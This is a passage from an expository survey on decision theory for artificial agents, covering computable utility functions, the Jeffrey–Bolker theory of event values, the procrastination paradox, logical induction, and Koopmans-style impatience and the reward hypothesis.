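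The outcomes must form a *computable Polish space*, which is a space with a notion of distance and no missing limit points. It must also have a list of outcomes that includes some as close as desired to any given outcome, and a program that computes the distance between any two outcomes on the list. Two examples are the real line, with the fractions as its list, and the space of infinite binary sequences, with the sequences that end in 0s forever as its list. The agent must rank all probability distributions over the space, including continuous ones such as the normal distribution. Its preferences must satisfy the independence and Archimedean axioms and be computably continuous.

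Under these conditions a computable utility function represents the preferences. As in the classical theorem, only its zero and unit are arbitrary.

The classical proof starts with two gambles, R and a better one S, and gives them utilities 0 and 1. Any gamble P between them is exactly as good as one particular mixture of R and S, and the probability of S in that mixture is P's utility. The proof shows that this probability exists but gives no way to compute it. Lopez-Wild's solution uses the lists of strictly better and strictly worse gambles that computable continuity guarantees. A mixture that gives S with probability q has utility q, so a program that lists the gambles strictly worse than this mixture lists exactly those with utility below q.

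A program can then approximate the utility of P. It searches in parallel for confirmation that P is better than the mixture with q = 1/3 or worse than the one with q = 2/3. At least one search must succeed, and either result removes a third of the range. After twelve rounds, the remaining interval is less than 0.01 wide. The program does not have to establish that P is *exactly* as good as some mixture, which a finite search might never confirm. Gambles outside the range need a different mixture. For example, if S is exactly as good as a one-quarter chance of P and a three-quarter chance of R, then 1 = ¼ × u(P), so P has utility 4.

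The procedure computes the utility function by consulting the preference relation as an oracle. The relation covers infinitely many hypothetical choices, while an economist observes only a few. The procedure also needs to start from a pair of gambles, R and S, where the agent prefers one to the other. If the agent is indifferent between all gambles, a search for such a pair never ends, and the searcher has no way to tell that it will continue forever.

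Prasad (2023), in *Expected Utility from a Constructive Viewpoint*, shows that this starting point is a problem for the classical theorem. He uses intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false, and he counts a preference as established only when some possible observation would confirm it. Suppose one lottery wins a prize with probability x and another wins the same prize with probability 1/2, and the agent can measure x ever more precisely but never exactly. If x is 1/2, every measurement leaves a range with values on both sides of 1/2, so the agent can never confirm that either lottery is better. It isn't indifferent either, because it can't rule out that a more precise measurement will favour one of them. Prasad calls this state an inability to compare.

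The classical theorem fails in this setting. Prasad constructs preferences that satisfy his versions of the axioms but that no continuous numerical utility represents, and he attributes the failure to states of knowledge in which no two lotteries are comparable. One repair is to assume that, around every such state, the agent either strictly prefers some lottery to another or is indifferent between all of them. Another is to restore the rule that every statement is true or false, which also makes any two lotteries comparable. He credits Douglas Bridges with the first constructive work on preference and utility, in the 1980s, and mentions that Richter and Wong treated the subject within computability theory in 1999.

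Lopez-Wild's partial converse, from a computable utility function back to such preferences, requires the space of outcomes to be *computably compact*. This means that a program can take any computable sequence of open sets that covers the space and find finitely many of them that also cover it. Unlike the space of infinite binary sequences, the real line is not computably compact, because the intervals from −1 to 1, −2 to 2 and so on cover the line, but no finite number of them does.

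Lopez-Wild leaves open whether the converse holds without compactness, but it fails for some computable utility functions. On the real line, let the utility of a number be the number itself, and consider a gamble that gives n² with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise. As n grows, the gamble approaches a guaranteed 0, but its expected utility is n. The gamble is therefore better than a guaranteed 1 for every n above 1, while its limit is worse, so the preferences are not continuous. Lopez-Wild's proof uses compactness only to find a bound on utility, so the same steps appear to work on any of his spaces if the utility function is bounded.

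None of this shows that a rational agent must have a computable utility function. The theorem assumes continuous preferences, so it does not apply to the button preference. It is relevant to the premise about evaluation mainly because it distinguishes the agent from an observer, who may have good reason to want a computable utility function even when the agent has no use for one.

### Finite worlds

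Another way to resist the argument is to deny that worlds are endless. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that theories of artificial agents should use only finite sets, because the universe can hold only a finite amount of information. He relies on a calculation by Seth Lloyd, from which he takes a limit of 10¹²⁴ bits over the next trillion years. He estimates that this period contains 5 × 10⁶¹ of the shortest physically meaningful time steps. (Dividing a trillion years by the step length he gives, 10⁻⁴³ seconds, yields about 3 × 10⁶², but the difference doesn't affect his argument.)

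Under these limits, a utility function is a finite table, and a program can compute any finite table. If each action and each observation is one of at most 2 to the power 10¹²⁴ possibilities, there are at most 2 to the power 10¹⁸⁶ histories, and utilities can take only as many values as the universe can represent. The word "ever" also stops being a problem, because over a finite domain "the agent presses at some time" means "it presses on day 1, or on day 2, or …", up to the last day. Hibbard uses this kind of expansion to show that every statement in a theory with a finite domain is decidable. He hopes this will avoid the problems that Gödel's incompleteness theorems cause for agents that act only on what they can prove.

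The restriction also helps with learning. Hibbard considers environments that a program with finite memory can generate, using random numbers if necessary, and looks for the single program that best explains a history. A program of some length n can store the observations and print them in order. It predicts the history with certainty and has prior weight 2⁻ⁿ, so no program longer than n bits can do better. The agent therefore needs to check only the finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, whereas AIXI's universal prior allows no such cut-off.

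Finiteness guarantees that a computation exists, but not that it is feasible. Hibbard says that his search takes time exponential in the length of the history and that an agent inside the universe could not perform it. A table with an entry for each of 2 to the power 10¹⁸⁶ histories would not fit into 10¹²⁴ bits, so only utility functions with a much shorter description are usable. One such description is "10 if the agent ever presses, −10 otherwise", which is just as short when there is no last day.

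An agent that isn't certain the universe is finite faces a further problem, because its utility function should cover every world it considers possible. If it gives even a small probability to an endless universe, it has to assign utilities to endless histories, whatever the true physics. Hibbard's trillion-year limit is also a chosen period, not a physical endpoint. Finite sets therefore suit an agent whose designers are willing to fix its horizon in advance, but they don't show that an agent with a different view of the future would be incoherent.

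### Two outcomes instead of endless histories

Worlds could also be less detailed. If the button is all the agent cares about, its designer could use just two outcomes, "pressed at some time" and "never pressed". The utility function is then a table with two entries, which any program can read. If the agent thinks it will press the button at some time with probability p, its expected utility is 20p − 10. It then only has to choose the action that makes p largest, and all the difficulty of predicting the future is in estimating p.

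It is usually easier to say which outcomes we like than which actions will bring them about. Anyone who knows the rules of Go can check who has won a finished game, but finding a winning move is hard, even for someone who knows that one exists.

Demski objects that the two outcomes are too coarse for the agent's own experience, because an agent observes only whether it has pressed the button on a particular day, never whether it "ever" presses it. He also gives an example of a preference that a two-entry table cannot represent. Each day is a string of bits, from which one program computes whether the agent pressed the button and another computes a reward for that day. The rewards are discounted so that their total always matters less than the button. For instance, the total might be between 0 and 1, so that a history is worth between 10 and 11 if the agent ever presses the button and between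 −10 and −9 if it never does.

A less drastic recoding can make the utility computable. The description of a history could begin with an extra bit that is 1 if the agent ever presses the button and 0 if it does not, followed by the days as before. A program could read the first bit, add up the discounted rewards, and compute the utility to any precision. However, Demski notes that some strings would then describe no history, such as a 1 followed by an endless series of days without a press. He challenges defenders of computable utility to find an encoding that makes the button preference computable, covers every history, and gives every string a meaning.

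No such coding exists if a program must also be able to translate each description back into the history it describes. For each t, we choose a description of a history in which the first press comes on day t. We can then build an infinite string d one symbol at a time, as in the proof that a continuous utility function has a best history, so that every prefix of d begins infinitely many of these descriptions. The translating program determines the first k days of d's history after reading some finite prefix of d. Some of the chosen descriptions with a first press after day k share that prefix, so those k days contain no press. Since this holds for every k, d describes the history in which the agent never presses, which is worth −10. But descriptions worth 10 share arbitrarily long prefixes with d, so no program can compute the utility from the description.

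Recoding therefore moves the difficulty from the utility function to the agent's probabilities. The extra bit is useful only to someone who already knows the whole future, so an agent partway through its history has to assign it a probability. This may be a good exchange, since agents need probabilities anyway. Recoding does refute the claim that a preference about whether something ever happens requires an uncomputable utility function however outcomes are defined. Whether the agent can compute the probability is a separate question, and it matters even more for approaches that assign values to events directly.

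### Whether discontinuous preferences are legitimate

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, accepts all these objections to the argument in a review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, but still sees no reason to allow discontinuous utility functions. She doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions, and is wary of generalising for its own sake when researchers do not yet understand the computable case well. She also finds discontinuous utility functions strange and poorly motivated, partly because an optimal policy may not exist for them.

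In Demski's example with daily rewards, the agent gets 10 if it ever presses the button and −10 if it never does. It also receives a reward of 1 on every day except the day it presses. These daily rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9, with weights that add up to 1. Pressing on day 1 is then worth 10.9, pressing on day 10 about 10.96 and pressing on day 44 about 10.999. Each extra day of waiting adds a little, but waiting forever is worth only −9. There is therefore no best day to press, even though the environment is completely predictable.

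Demski says that an agent in such a situation should aim for a bounded loss instead of perfection. Here, pressing on day 44 comes within about 0.001 of the upper limit of 11. Finding such a policy in an unknown environment can be much harder, as Yang and colleagues' result on "eventually" goals shows. Demski hopes that allowing more preferences will ultimately help with guarantees about learning, but says he has done nothing to confirm this.

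Demski allows discontinuous preferences mainly because he wants a theory of rational preference to cover everything coherent, so that it doesn't exclude preferences humans actually have. For example, many people would prefer that life never die out, or that somebody eventually settle an open mathematical problem, and may not care much about the date. He also thinks that people might go on refining their values indefinitely, never arriving at a finished utility function. That would be a different kind of uncomputability from the one in the button example. If the refinement followed a program and converged, the function it converged to would be limit-computable and could still be continuous.

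Examples like these are weaker evidence than they seem, because people may discount the distant future without noticing. Someone who owns a machine that pays out when a certain program halts seems to want the program to halt, however late. But a payment after the owner's death may be worth nothing to them, and a preference for the program to halt within their lifetime is continuous.

An observer also cannot show from a finite list of strict preferences that a person's utility function is discontinuous. In the continuous version of the button preference, first pressing on day t is worth −10 + 20γᵗ for some γ below 1. As γ approaches 1, the expected utility of every gamble approaches its value under the original function, so for any finite list of strict preferences that fit the original, some γ fits them all. For example, an agent with the original preference would rather be certain to press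 on day 1,000 than have a 99 per cent chance of pressing on day 1 and otherwise never press. The continuous version reverses this choice when γ = 0.999 but agrees with it when γ = 0.999999.

The choice still matters to a designer because no single γ is right for every decision. With γ = 0.999999, the agent gets the same comparison wrong once the certain press is more than about 10,000 days away. A designer who insists on a computable utility function over whole histories has to decide in advance how long a delay the agent should tolerate, and any limit is wrong if the designer does not mind delay.

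## Values assigned to events instead of whole worlds

A designer does not need to set such a limit if the agent assigns values to propositions, such as "I press the button at some time", and never has to evaluate a whole history. Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed such a theory in the 1960s. Demski recommends it in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* as an alternative to reductive utility. He also likes it because it treats tables and chairs the same way as quarks, so an agent can value anything it can think about without first translating it into physics.

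### The Jeffrey–Bolker theory

The theory starts with an *algebra* of propositions, a collection that contains "not X", "X and Y" and "X or Y" whenever it contains X and Y. The agent's own actions are propositions too, and *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* lists "I will pick up the pen" alongside "It rains". The algebra has no smallest members, which means every possible proposition divides into two more specific ones that are also possible. For example, "the agent never presses" divides into "it never presses and it rains on day 1" and "it never presses and day 1 is dry". The algebra therefore contains no complete histories, because a complete history would answer every question and could not be divided. Demski doubts that Jeffrey was philosophically committed to the assumption that there are no smallest members, and credits Zoltan Domotor with a much more general version.

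Each proposition X has a probability P(X), which is positive unless X is impossible. Each possible proposition also has a *desirability* U(X), which measures how welcome the news that X is true would be. If X and Y cannot both be true, the desirability of "X or Y" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities:

U(X or Y) = [P(X)U(X) + P(Y)U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]

Suppose "I press this week" has probability 0.3 and desirability 10, and "I never press" has probability 0.1 and desirability −10. Then "I press this week or never" has desirability (3 − 1)/0.4 = 5. The formula relates the values of propositions to each other without using the values of worlds.

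An agent chooses the available action with the highest desirability, which depends on everything the action is evidence for, not only on what it causes. Defenders of the causal view dispute this rule because they think only an action's effects should count. Joyce, a leading defender of that view, nevertheless favours the Jeffrey–Bolker framework.

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, says that the Bolker-Jeffrey theory differs in several important respects from the versions of expected utility theory economists commonly use. For example, von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given, while Bolker derives both probabilities and desirabilities from the agent's preferences. Bolker's agent also ranks only propositions it considers possible and does not have to compare every imaginable gamble.

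If X and Y are incompatible and the agent prefers X to Y, the *averaging* axiom requires it to rank "X or Y" between them. The *impartiality* axiom concerns a test of whether two propositions are equally probable. Suppose A, B and C are mutually incompatible, A and B both have desirability 4, and C has desirability 10 and probability 0.2. If A has probability 0.2, "A or C" has desirability 7, and if B has probability 0.6, "B or C" has desirability 5.5. The agent is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C" only if A and B are equally probable. Impartiality requires the test to have the same result for every C that is incompatible with A and B and is better or worse than both. A continuity axiom covers infinite sequences of propositions.

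In *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, Bolker explains how these axioms produce the numbers. Let V(A) be the product of A's probability and its desirability, and for any number x define J(x, A) = xP(A) − V(A). For a fixed x, J is additive, so if A and B are incompatible, its value for "A or B" is the sum of its values for A and B. For a fixed A, J increases with x and equals zero exactly when x is A's desirability. Averaging and continuity guarantee that some function with these properties represents the preferences. Bolker proves that it can take the form xP − V if and only if the preferences are impartial.

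The resulting probabilities need not be unique. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that it will press at some time and that it never will, so its overall expected utility is 0. If we multiply the probability of every proposition X by 1 + 0.05U(X) and divide its desirability by the same factor, the averaging formula still holds and the ranking of propositions doesn't change. But pressing at some time now has probability 0.75 and desirability 6.67, and never pressing has probability 0.25 and desirability −20. The agent's preferences therefore don't determine the probability it assigns to an eventual press. A comment on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* mentions that assuming unbounded utility or adding direct comparisons of probability would make the probabilities unique.

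### Updating the value of the button

Demski applies the theory to an agent that initially gives probability 1/2 to never pressing and probability 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ to pressing on day n. Pressing on day 1 then has probability 1/4, pressing on day 2 has probability 1/8, and pressing at some time has probability 1/2. As before, pressing at some time is worth 10 and never pressing is worth −10, so the initial expected utility is 0.

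After n days without a press, the days still to come have a total prior probability of 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾, while "never" still has 1/2. The chance of an eventual press is therefore

2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ / (1/2 + 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾) = 1/(1 + 2ⁿ)

This is 1/3 after one day, 1/5 after two and 1/9 after three, so the expected utility falls to −3.33, −6 and −7.78. After ten days it is about −9.98. These values satisfy the averaging formula. On the first morning the agent assigns probability 1/4 to a press that day and 3/4 to no press, and ¼ × 10 + ¾ × (−3.33) = 0, which is the expected utility at that point.

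A program can compute each of these values from the number of days that have passed, although no program can compute the utility function on whole histories. This does not contradict the continuity theorem, because the program starts with a probability that the agent never presses and revises it each day. It doesn't have to determine from an endless string of zeros that the agent never presses.

The example shows how an agent updates, not how it chooses. An agent that could press the button itself would do so at once, since pressing is worth 10 and waiting a day leaves it with −3.33. The prior gives only a 1/4 chance of a press on the first day, so it suits an observer who doesn't know how the machine works better than it suits an agent in control of the button. Demski acknowledges this, and adds that a more complicated prior could make the expected values extremely hard to calculate.

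### A button controlled by a random program

Kosoy asks how often an uncomputable utility function has computable expected values, and gives an example where it does not. At the beginning of time, fair coin tosses select a program, as in Solomonoff's prior. A machine then runs the program for one step a day and presses the button on the day the program halts. If the program never halts, the machine never presses the button.

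The probability of any finite history is easy to define and compute. A program that halts within n steps has read at most n random bits, so we can try all 2ⁿ strings of n bits, run the machine for n steps on each, and count how many make it halt on day n. We can also simulate this world efficiently by tossing the coins and running the program they select.

But the probability that the machine *ever* presses is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's halting probability, Ω. It is the sum of 2⁻ᴸ over all halting programs, where L is the program's length in bits. Ω is a version of Specker's number S that weights programs by length, and it is uncomputable for the same reason. The expected utility is 20Ω − 10, so it is uncomputable too.

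Waiting doesn't make the chance of a press computable. Let Ωₙ be the computable probability that a random program halts within n steps. After n days without a press, the chance of an eventual press is (Ω − Ωₙ)/(1 − Ωₙ). If we could compute this ratio for any single n, we could solve for Ω, which is uncomputable.

Demski's prior and Kosoy's differ in how quickly the remaining chance of a press shrinks. Under Demski's, the probability that the first press comes after day n is 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾, so adding up the chances for the first 20 days gives the total to within a millionth. If the daily chances are computable, the chance of an eventual press is computable if and only if a program can find, for any margin, a day after which the remaining chance is below that margin. No program can do this for Kosoy's machine, because some short programs run for longer than any computable bound before they halt.

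The example matters most when the agent cannot press the button itself. Suppose we offer it a choice between a guaranteed utility of c and whatever the machine produces. The agent can find ever better lower bounds on Ω by running programs, so it will eventually learn if the machine is worth more than c. If the machine is worth less, the agent may never find out. No program can choose correctly for every fraction c, because such a program could compute Ω by repeatedly halving an interval. But an agent with its own button can press it and get 10 without knowing Ω.

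Kosoy's example shows that computable daily chances are not enough to make event values computable. It does not rule out discontinuous preferences in a computable agent, because the difficulty comes from the proposition "the machine presses at some time", and an agent using a table with two outcomes would have the same difficulty with that proposition's probability. Kosoy complains more broadly that Demski's proposal is incomplete. He would have to specify the language of the propositions, explain how the agent revises their values after an observation, and prove that the result gives useful guidance. She also thinks that infra-Bayesian methods can handle high-level concepts without giving up utility functions.

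### From event values back to worlds

If the propositions are sets of worlds, we can usually recover a utility function from their desirabilities. Bolker points out that the utility function u is then the *Radon–Nikodym derivative* of V with respect to P, a density that gives the value per unit of probability. If the worlds are histories and utility is bounded, the desirability of the first n symbols converges to the utility of the whole history as n grows, with probability 1, by a standard theorem about conditional expectations.

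In Demski's example, the desirabilities along the all-zero history are 0, −3.33, −6, −7.78 and so on, converging to −10. Along any other history, they reach 10 at the first press and stay there. More generally, if a program can compute the desirability of every prefix that has positive probability, its outputs along almost every history converge to that history's utility. A utility function with computable event values can therefore be limit-computable without being computable, but it must be at least limit-computable outside a set of histories with probability zero.

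Event values contain no information about a set of histories with probability zero. If the agent is certain that it will press the button at some time, every proposition with positive probability has desirability 10, and the agent's values are the same as those of an agent that does not care about the button. A utility function can still assign −10 to never pressing, but the Jeffrey–Bolker theory assigns it no desirability because the theory applies only to propositions with positive probability.

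Demski conjectures that more agents have computable event values than have computable utility functions, but says he has not shown this in detail. His example proves the conjecture for propositions about finitely many days. Any utility function that gives these propositions the same desirabilities as the button function must agree with it except on a set of probability zero. The all-zero history has probability 1/2, so its utility must be −10. For every n, a first press on day n also has positive probability, so some history that starts with n − 1 zeros and then a 1 must have utility 10. This makes the function discontinuous, so no program can compute it.

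The other half of the conjecture is that a computable utility function and computable probabilities always yield computable event values. This is true for propositions about finitely many days, because a program can approximate the utility from a finite table of prefixes and then average over the table. It can fail for propositions about infinitely many days, such as "the machine presses at some time" in Kosoy's example. The finite histories in that example have computable probabilities, but the proposition has probability Ω whatever the utility function.

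The translation is less direct if the algebra does not consist of sets of worlds. Demski has heard of a construction that uses *ultrafilters* but could not find it. An ultrafilter is in effect a complete list of yes-or-no answers, one for each proposition in the algebra, in which no finite set of answers is contradictory. Each list can serve as a world. Demski calls the construction very non-constructive, and for large algebras the usual proof that ultrafilters exist relies on the axiom of choice, which gives no method for finding one.

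The button needs only a small algebra, whose questions are "does the agent press on day n?" for each n, and "does it ever press?". Every ordinary history determines a list of answers. One extra list has "yes" for "does it ever press?" and "no" for every day. No finite part of this list is contradictory, because the press could always come on a later day. This list corresponds to the meaningless string in Demski's recoding. As in that recoding, the utility function becomes computable if we include the list as an extra world with utility 10.

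Whether computable event values can represent preferences that computable utility functions can't therefore depends on what counts as a world. The button preference is one such preference if worlds are ordinary histories, but not if we admit the extra world. Admitting that world doesn't settle whether there are other such preferences.

Samet and Schmeidler (2019) take worlds as given, which avoids the problem of constructing them. Each state describes everything, including the consequence for the agent, and the agent ranks sets of these states. If the ranking satisfies certain axioms, they can represent it by conditional expected utility and derive the consequences from the ranking.

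*Countable additivity* gives the extra world probability zero, because it requires the probability of an eventual press to equal the sum of the probabilities of a first press on day 1, day 2 and so on. Ordinary additivity applies only to finitely many propositions at a time, so it allows the extra world to have positive probability. An agent that follows only this weaker rule can be certain that it will press at some time and also certain, for each day, that it will not press on that day. Each day it would assign desirability 10 to waiting, and it would never press.

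Demski sees being able to drop countable additivity as an advantage, because an agent that considers only finitely many propositions cannot enforce it. Bolker's theorem doesn't allow this, because it assumes that the algebra contains infinite combinations of propositions, and its continuity axiom then makes the probabilities countably additive. Demski needs a weaker theory that keeps the averaging formula but drops continuity. Such a theory suits finite reasoners better, but it allows an agent to be certain that a button will be pressed when it never is.

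### The original procrastination paradox

Agents that trust their successors' reasoning can end up with the same belief. This was the original procrastination paradox, which Yudkowsky (2013) wrote up in *The Procrastination Paradox* at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He credits the work mainly to Marcello Herreshoff, Jacob Hilton, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong.

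Suppose there is one agent for each day, and each gets utility 1 if it or any later agent presses the button, and 0 otherwise. Each agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will. Every agent knows that the others follow this rule and trusts whatever the next agent proves.

The agent on day 1 can then reason that tomorrow's agent will either press or have proved that a later agent will. Since its proofs are reliable, somebody will press after today in either case, so there is no need to press now. The agent on day 2 can reason the same way about day 3, and so on. No agent ever presses, although each has a proof that a later one will.

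A theorem in Yudkowsky's note shows where the error is. It concerns an infinite sequence of theories, each of which includes Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If each theory proves that the next one is *sound*, meaning that everything the next one proves is true, then all of them have only *nonstandard models*. These structures satisfy the axioms but also contain "numbers" larger than every ordinary whole number. In such a structure, "an agent presses on some day" can be true because of a day with a nonstandard number, even though no agent presses on any ordinary day. The agents' theories are consistent, but they describe something like the extra world of the last section.

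Löb's theorem prevents us from avoiding the infinite sequence by giving all the agents the same theory and letting it prove its own soundness. By the theorem, if a theory proves "if this theory proves A, then A is true", it also proves A. A theory that proved this implication for every A would therefore prove everything, including 0 = 1. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) describes the consequence for two machines that reason in the same system. Even if the first knows that the second reasons correctly and has proved a statement, it cannot act on that information. His solution adds a predicate for what an agent may assert, as distinct from what it can prove.

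*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes two ways an agent's trust in its future self can fail. An agent that trusts its future self because it trusts its own reasoning is inconsistent, while one that has no reason for this trust tends to be consistent but unsound, and may put off tasks forever.

A weaker form of trust avoids the theorem. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists a report by Fallenstein on an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which proves the next one *consistent*. Consistency is enough to trust a claim that something never happens, such as "no agent ever breaks the machine", provided a program could check each day. If an agent did break it, a theory that had proved the claim could also prove the break by calculation, so it would be inconsistent. But the goal here depends on the claim "a later agent will press", which a consistent theory can prove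 even if it is false, because no finite number of days without a press refutes it.

The paradox does not depend on formal proof. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* replaces the theories with an oracle that answers questions about the probable behaviour of machines, including machines that consult the oracle. Each agent must press if the probability of a later press is below 1, and may do anything otherwise. If the probability that agent 5 or a later agent presses were below 1, the probability that agent 6 or a later agent presses would be below 1 too. Agent 5 would then have to press, which would make the first probability 1, a contradiction. The same argument applies to every agent, so the oracle must assign probability 1 to a press on or after any given day. Every agent is then free to do nothing, so the oracle can assign probability 1 to a press that never happens.

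These problems differ from the plain button preference, under which the agent knows what to do even though its utility function is uncomputable. The paradox concerns agents that reason about their own or their successors' future choices and rely on a later button press that never happens. Breaking ties in favour of pressing would solve the version above, since no agent gains by waiting, but this rule fails once waiting has even a small advantage.

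A reader of the reflective oracles post objected that infinite buck-passing is unlikely to happen in practice, and that many methods of reasoning break down when agents can wait forever. If there is a last agent, it has nobody to rely on and must press. A reply in the same discussion was that humans see immediately that somebody has to press, even in the infinite case, so a theory that misses this fails to capture how they reason. Fallenstein suggested using only continuous utility functions, so that very late actions hardly matter. The post's author thought this would probably permit an optimality proof, but wasn't sure we want this restriction, since a wonderful civilisation that eventually dies out would be almost as good as one that never does, provided it lasts long enough.

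### Logical induction

Demski prefers to combine event values with *logical induction*, a method that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016 for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The method treats probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement is worth 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Programs with different strategies trade these shares, and the method sets prices so that no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

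The logical induction criterion replaces the usual demand for perfect coherence. An agent is open to a *Dutch book* if it would accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. A limited reasoner can't avoid every Dutch book, because some depend on mathematical facts it has not yet worked out, but no efficient strategy can exploit a logical inductor without limit. The probability it assigns to each statement also converges, to 1 if the statement is provable and to 0 if it is refutable, and the limiting probabilities are coherent with each other. A program can run a logical inductor, though very slowly.

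In Demski's version, the agent is uncertain about its utility, much as it might be about an unknown digit of π, and needs only an estimate. Traders buy and sell shares in utility as well as in statements. If the agent receives rewards, the shares pay them out as they arrive. If it never receives any, the shares still have a price, which Demski compares to that of collectors' items, and trading gradually makes the estimates consistent with each other. Traders can also bet on what will happen if the agent takes a particular action.

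In the simple button example, such an agent presses if it has any doubt that it will press later, because pressing is worth 10, while waiting is worth 20p − 10, where p is the probability of a later press. But Demski says that if there is a real benefit to waiting, the agent may postpone forever. Logical induction does not guarantee the right answer about whether a program halts or whether an agent will stop procrastinating. If a program halts, running it will prove this, and the probability of halting tends to 1. If it runs forever but the agent's axioms cannot prove this, the probability of halting stays above 0, whatever the agent observes.

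Suppose waiting always saves the agent 0.1 in effort, and each day it gives full weight to that day's effort and none to the effort of pressing later. It will wait whenever the expected loss, 20(1 − p), is less than 0.1, or when p is above 0.995. If p settles at 0.999, the agent waits every day and never presses. No efficient trader can profit without limit from this mistake, because the claim "it will press later" is never shown to be false.

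The result is different if the benefit of waiting shrinks. In the earlier example with daily rewards, the most the agent can gain by not pressing on day t is 0.1 × 0.9ᵗ⁻¹. With p fixed at 0.999, the expected loss from waiting is 0.02, so pressing becomes the better choice on day 17. A logical inductor never becomes certain of a statement that its axioms cannot prove, and sound axioms cannot prove that an agent will press if it never does. The agent's doubt therefore cannot shrink to zero, and the expected loss it causes will eventually exceed the shrinking benefit. This assumes that the agent correctly estimates the value of pressing. Demski notes that only bets about the action the agent takes receive feedback, so an agent that has always waited may estimate that value poorly.

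Demski accepts that endless postponement can be coherent in this framework. He compares an agent's false belief that it will eventually stop procrastinating to a belief in nonstandard numbers, which is also logically consistent. The agent has examined its own decisions as well as it can, and no finite observation will correct its mistake.

He therefore treats procrastination as a problem of aligning a system with the people who build it. There is no infallible test for whether an agent will procrastinate forever, so he would rely on human judgement. If people looking at the system want it to press the button now, it is misaligned, and its training should take their feedback into account. But people watching the agent also see only finitely many days. If they always intervene after a fixed number of days, they impose a deadline that the original preference did not have. If they are willing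 to wait indefinitely for a good enough reason, they can make the same mistake as the agent.

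## Valuing an endless future with and without discounting

Imposing a deadline on a procrastinating agent makes very late presses worthless. Discounting has a similar effect but works gradually, making each press worth a little less than an earlier one would have been. A few plausible conditions on preferences over endless futures already imply discounting, so it need not be an arbitrary concession to impatience.

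### Why continuity leads to impatience

A history that gives the agent a payoff every day produces an endless *stream* of payoffs. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) assumed that a continuous utility function ranks the streams, that the first day's payoff makes a difference, and that a best and a worst stream exist. He also assumed that the value of one day's payoff does not depend on what comes before or after it. His most distinctive assumption was *stationarity*, which means that if two streams begin with the same payoff, removing it and moving the rest a day earlier does not change which stream is better. From these assumptions he derived impatience for broad classes of streams, meaning that the agent prefers to have the better of two payoffs first.

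A short argument shows how this happens when continuity means that streams with a long enough common prefix have similar utilities. Let g be a good day and b a bad one, and suppose the agent prefers g b b b … to b b b b …. If postponing the good day by one day did not make the stream worse, b g b b … would be at least as good as g b b b …. By stationarity, we can put another bad day in front of both, so b b g b … would be at least as good as b g b b …. Repeating this step shows that a good day, however late, would be at least as good as one on day 1. But by continuity, the utility of a stream with a very late good day must approach that of b b b b …, just as the utility of a very late press had to approach that of never pressing. Since b b b b … is worse than g b b b …, postponing the good day must make the stream worse.

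The button preference avoids this conclusion only because it is discontinuous. Adding a day of waiting to the start of two histories never changes which is better, and the agent doesn't mind any finite delay.

Koopmans used a weaker kind of continuity. He measured the distance between two streams by their largest difference on any single day, so a stream with one good day in the distant future does not come close to b b b b …, and the argument above fails. The assumption of a best and a worst stream still rules out a sum in which later days count at least as much as the first, because it bounds utility. In such a sum, replacing n bad days with good ones adds at least n times the difference between them, which exceeds any bound as n grows.

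*The Koopmans Axiomatization* on the HET Website explains that only the order of the utilities matters in Koopmans's theorem, so impatience does not depend on the scale used to measure utility. Epstein (1983) extended the postulates to gambles over streams and obtained stronger results about impatience and the form of the utility function.

### When preferences reduce to a sum of rewards

Reinforcement learning researchers usually start from rewards and add them up. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies the preferences over gambles on finite histories for which the hypothesis holds.

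If the preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, some utility function u on finite histories represents them. We can then define the reward for a step as the change in u it causes. However, this reward may depend on the entire history, so an agent would need a complete memory to compute it. Bowling and colleagues want a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action, a pair they call a *transition*.

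For this they need one more axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Each transition t has a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, and putting t in front of two histories A and B multiplies the difference between their values by that factor:

u(tA) − u(tB) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

The axiom is stated only in terms of preferences. For example, if γ(t) is 0.5, the agent must be indifferent between two gambles. One gives tA with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, and the other gives tB with probability 2/3 and A with probability 1/3.

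To get a sum of rewards, let B be the empty history and set its utility to 0. The equation becomes u(tA) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A), so u(t) is the reward for the transition t, and γ(t) multiplies the value of everything after it. Applying the equation to A, then to what remains of A, and so on, turns the utility of the whole history into a discounted sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences have this form if and only if they satisfy all the axioms.

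Some ordinary preferences violate the extra axiom. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes a diner who prefers pizza to pasta but dislikes eating the same thing twice in a row. After a pizza dinner, the diner may prefer pasta, but multiplying by a factor between 0 and 1 cannot reverse the original preference. A designer can fix this by including the previous dinner in each observation, so that the reward can depend on it.

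These axioms don't require the agent to be impatient, because a finite history has a finite sum even when γ(t) is always 1. The button preference satisfies all of them. On a scale from 0 to 20, waiting has reward 0 and factor 1, while pressing has reward 20 and factor 0, so nothing after the press matters. Koopmans's argument for impatience relies on continuity over *infinite* streams, which Bowling and colleagues don't assume.

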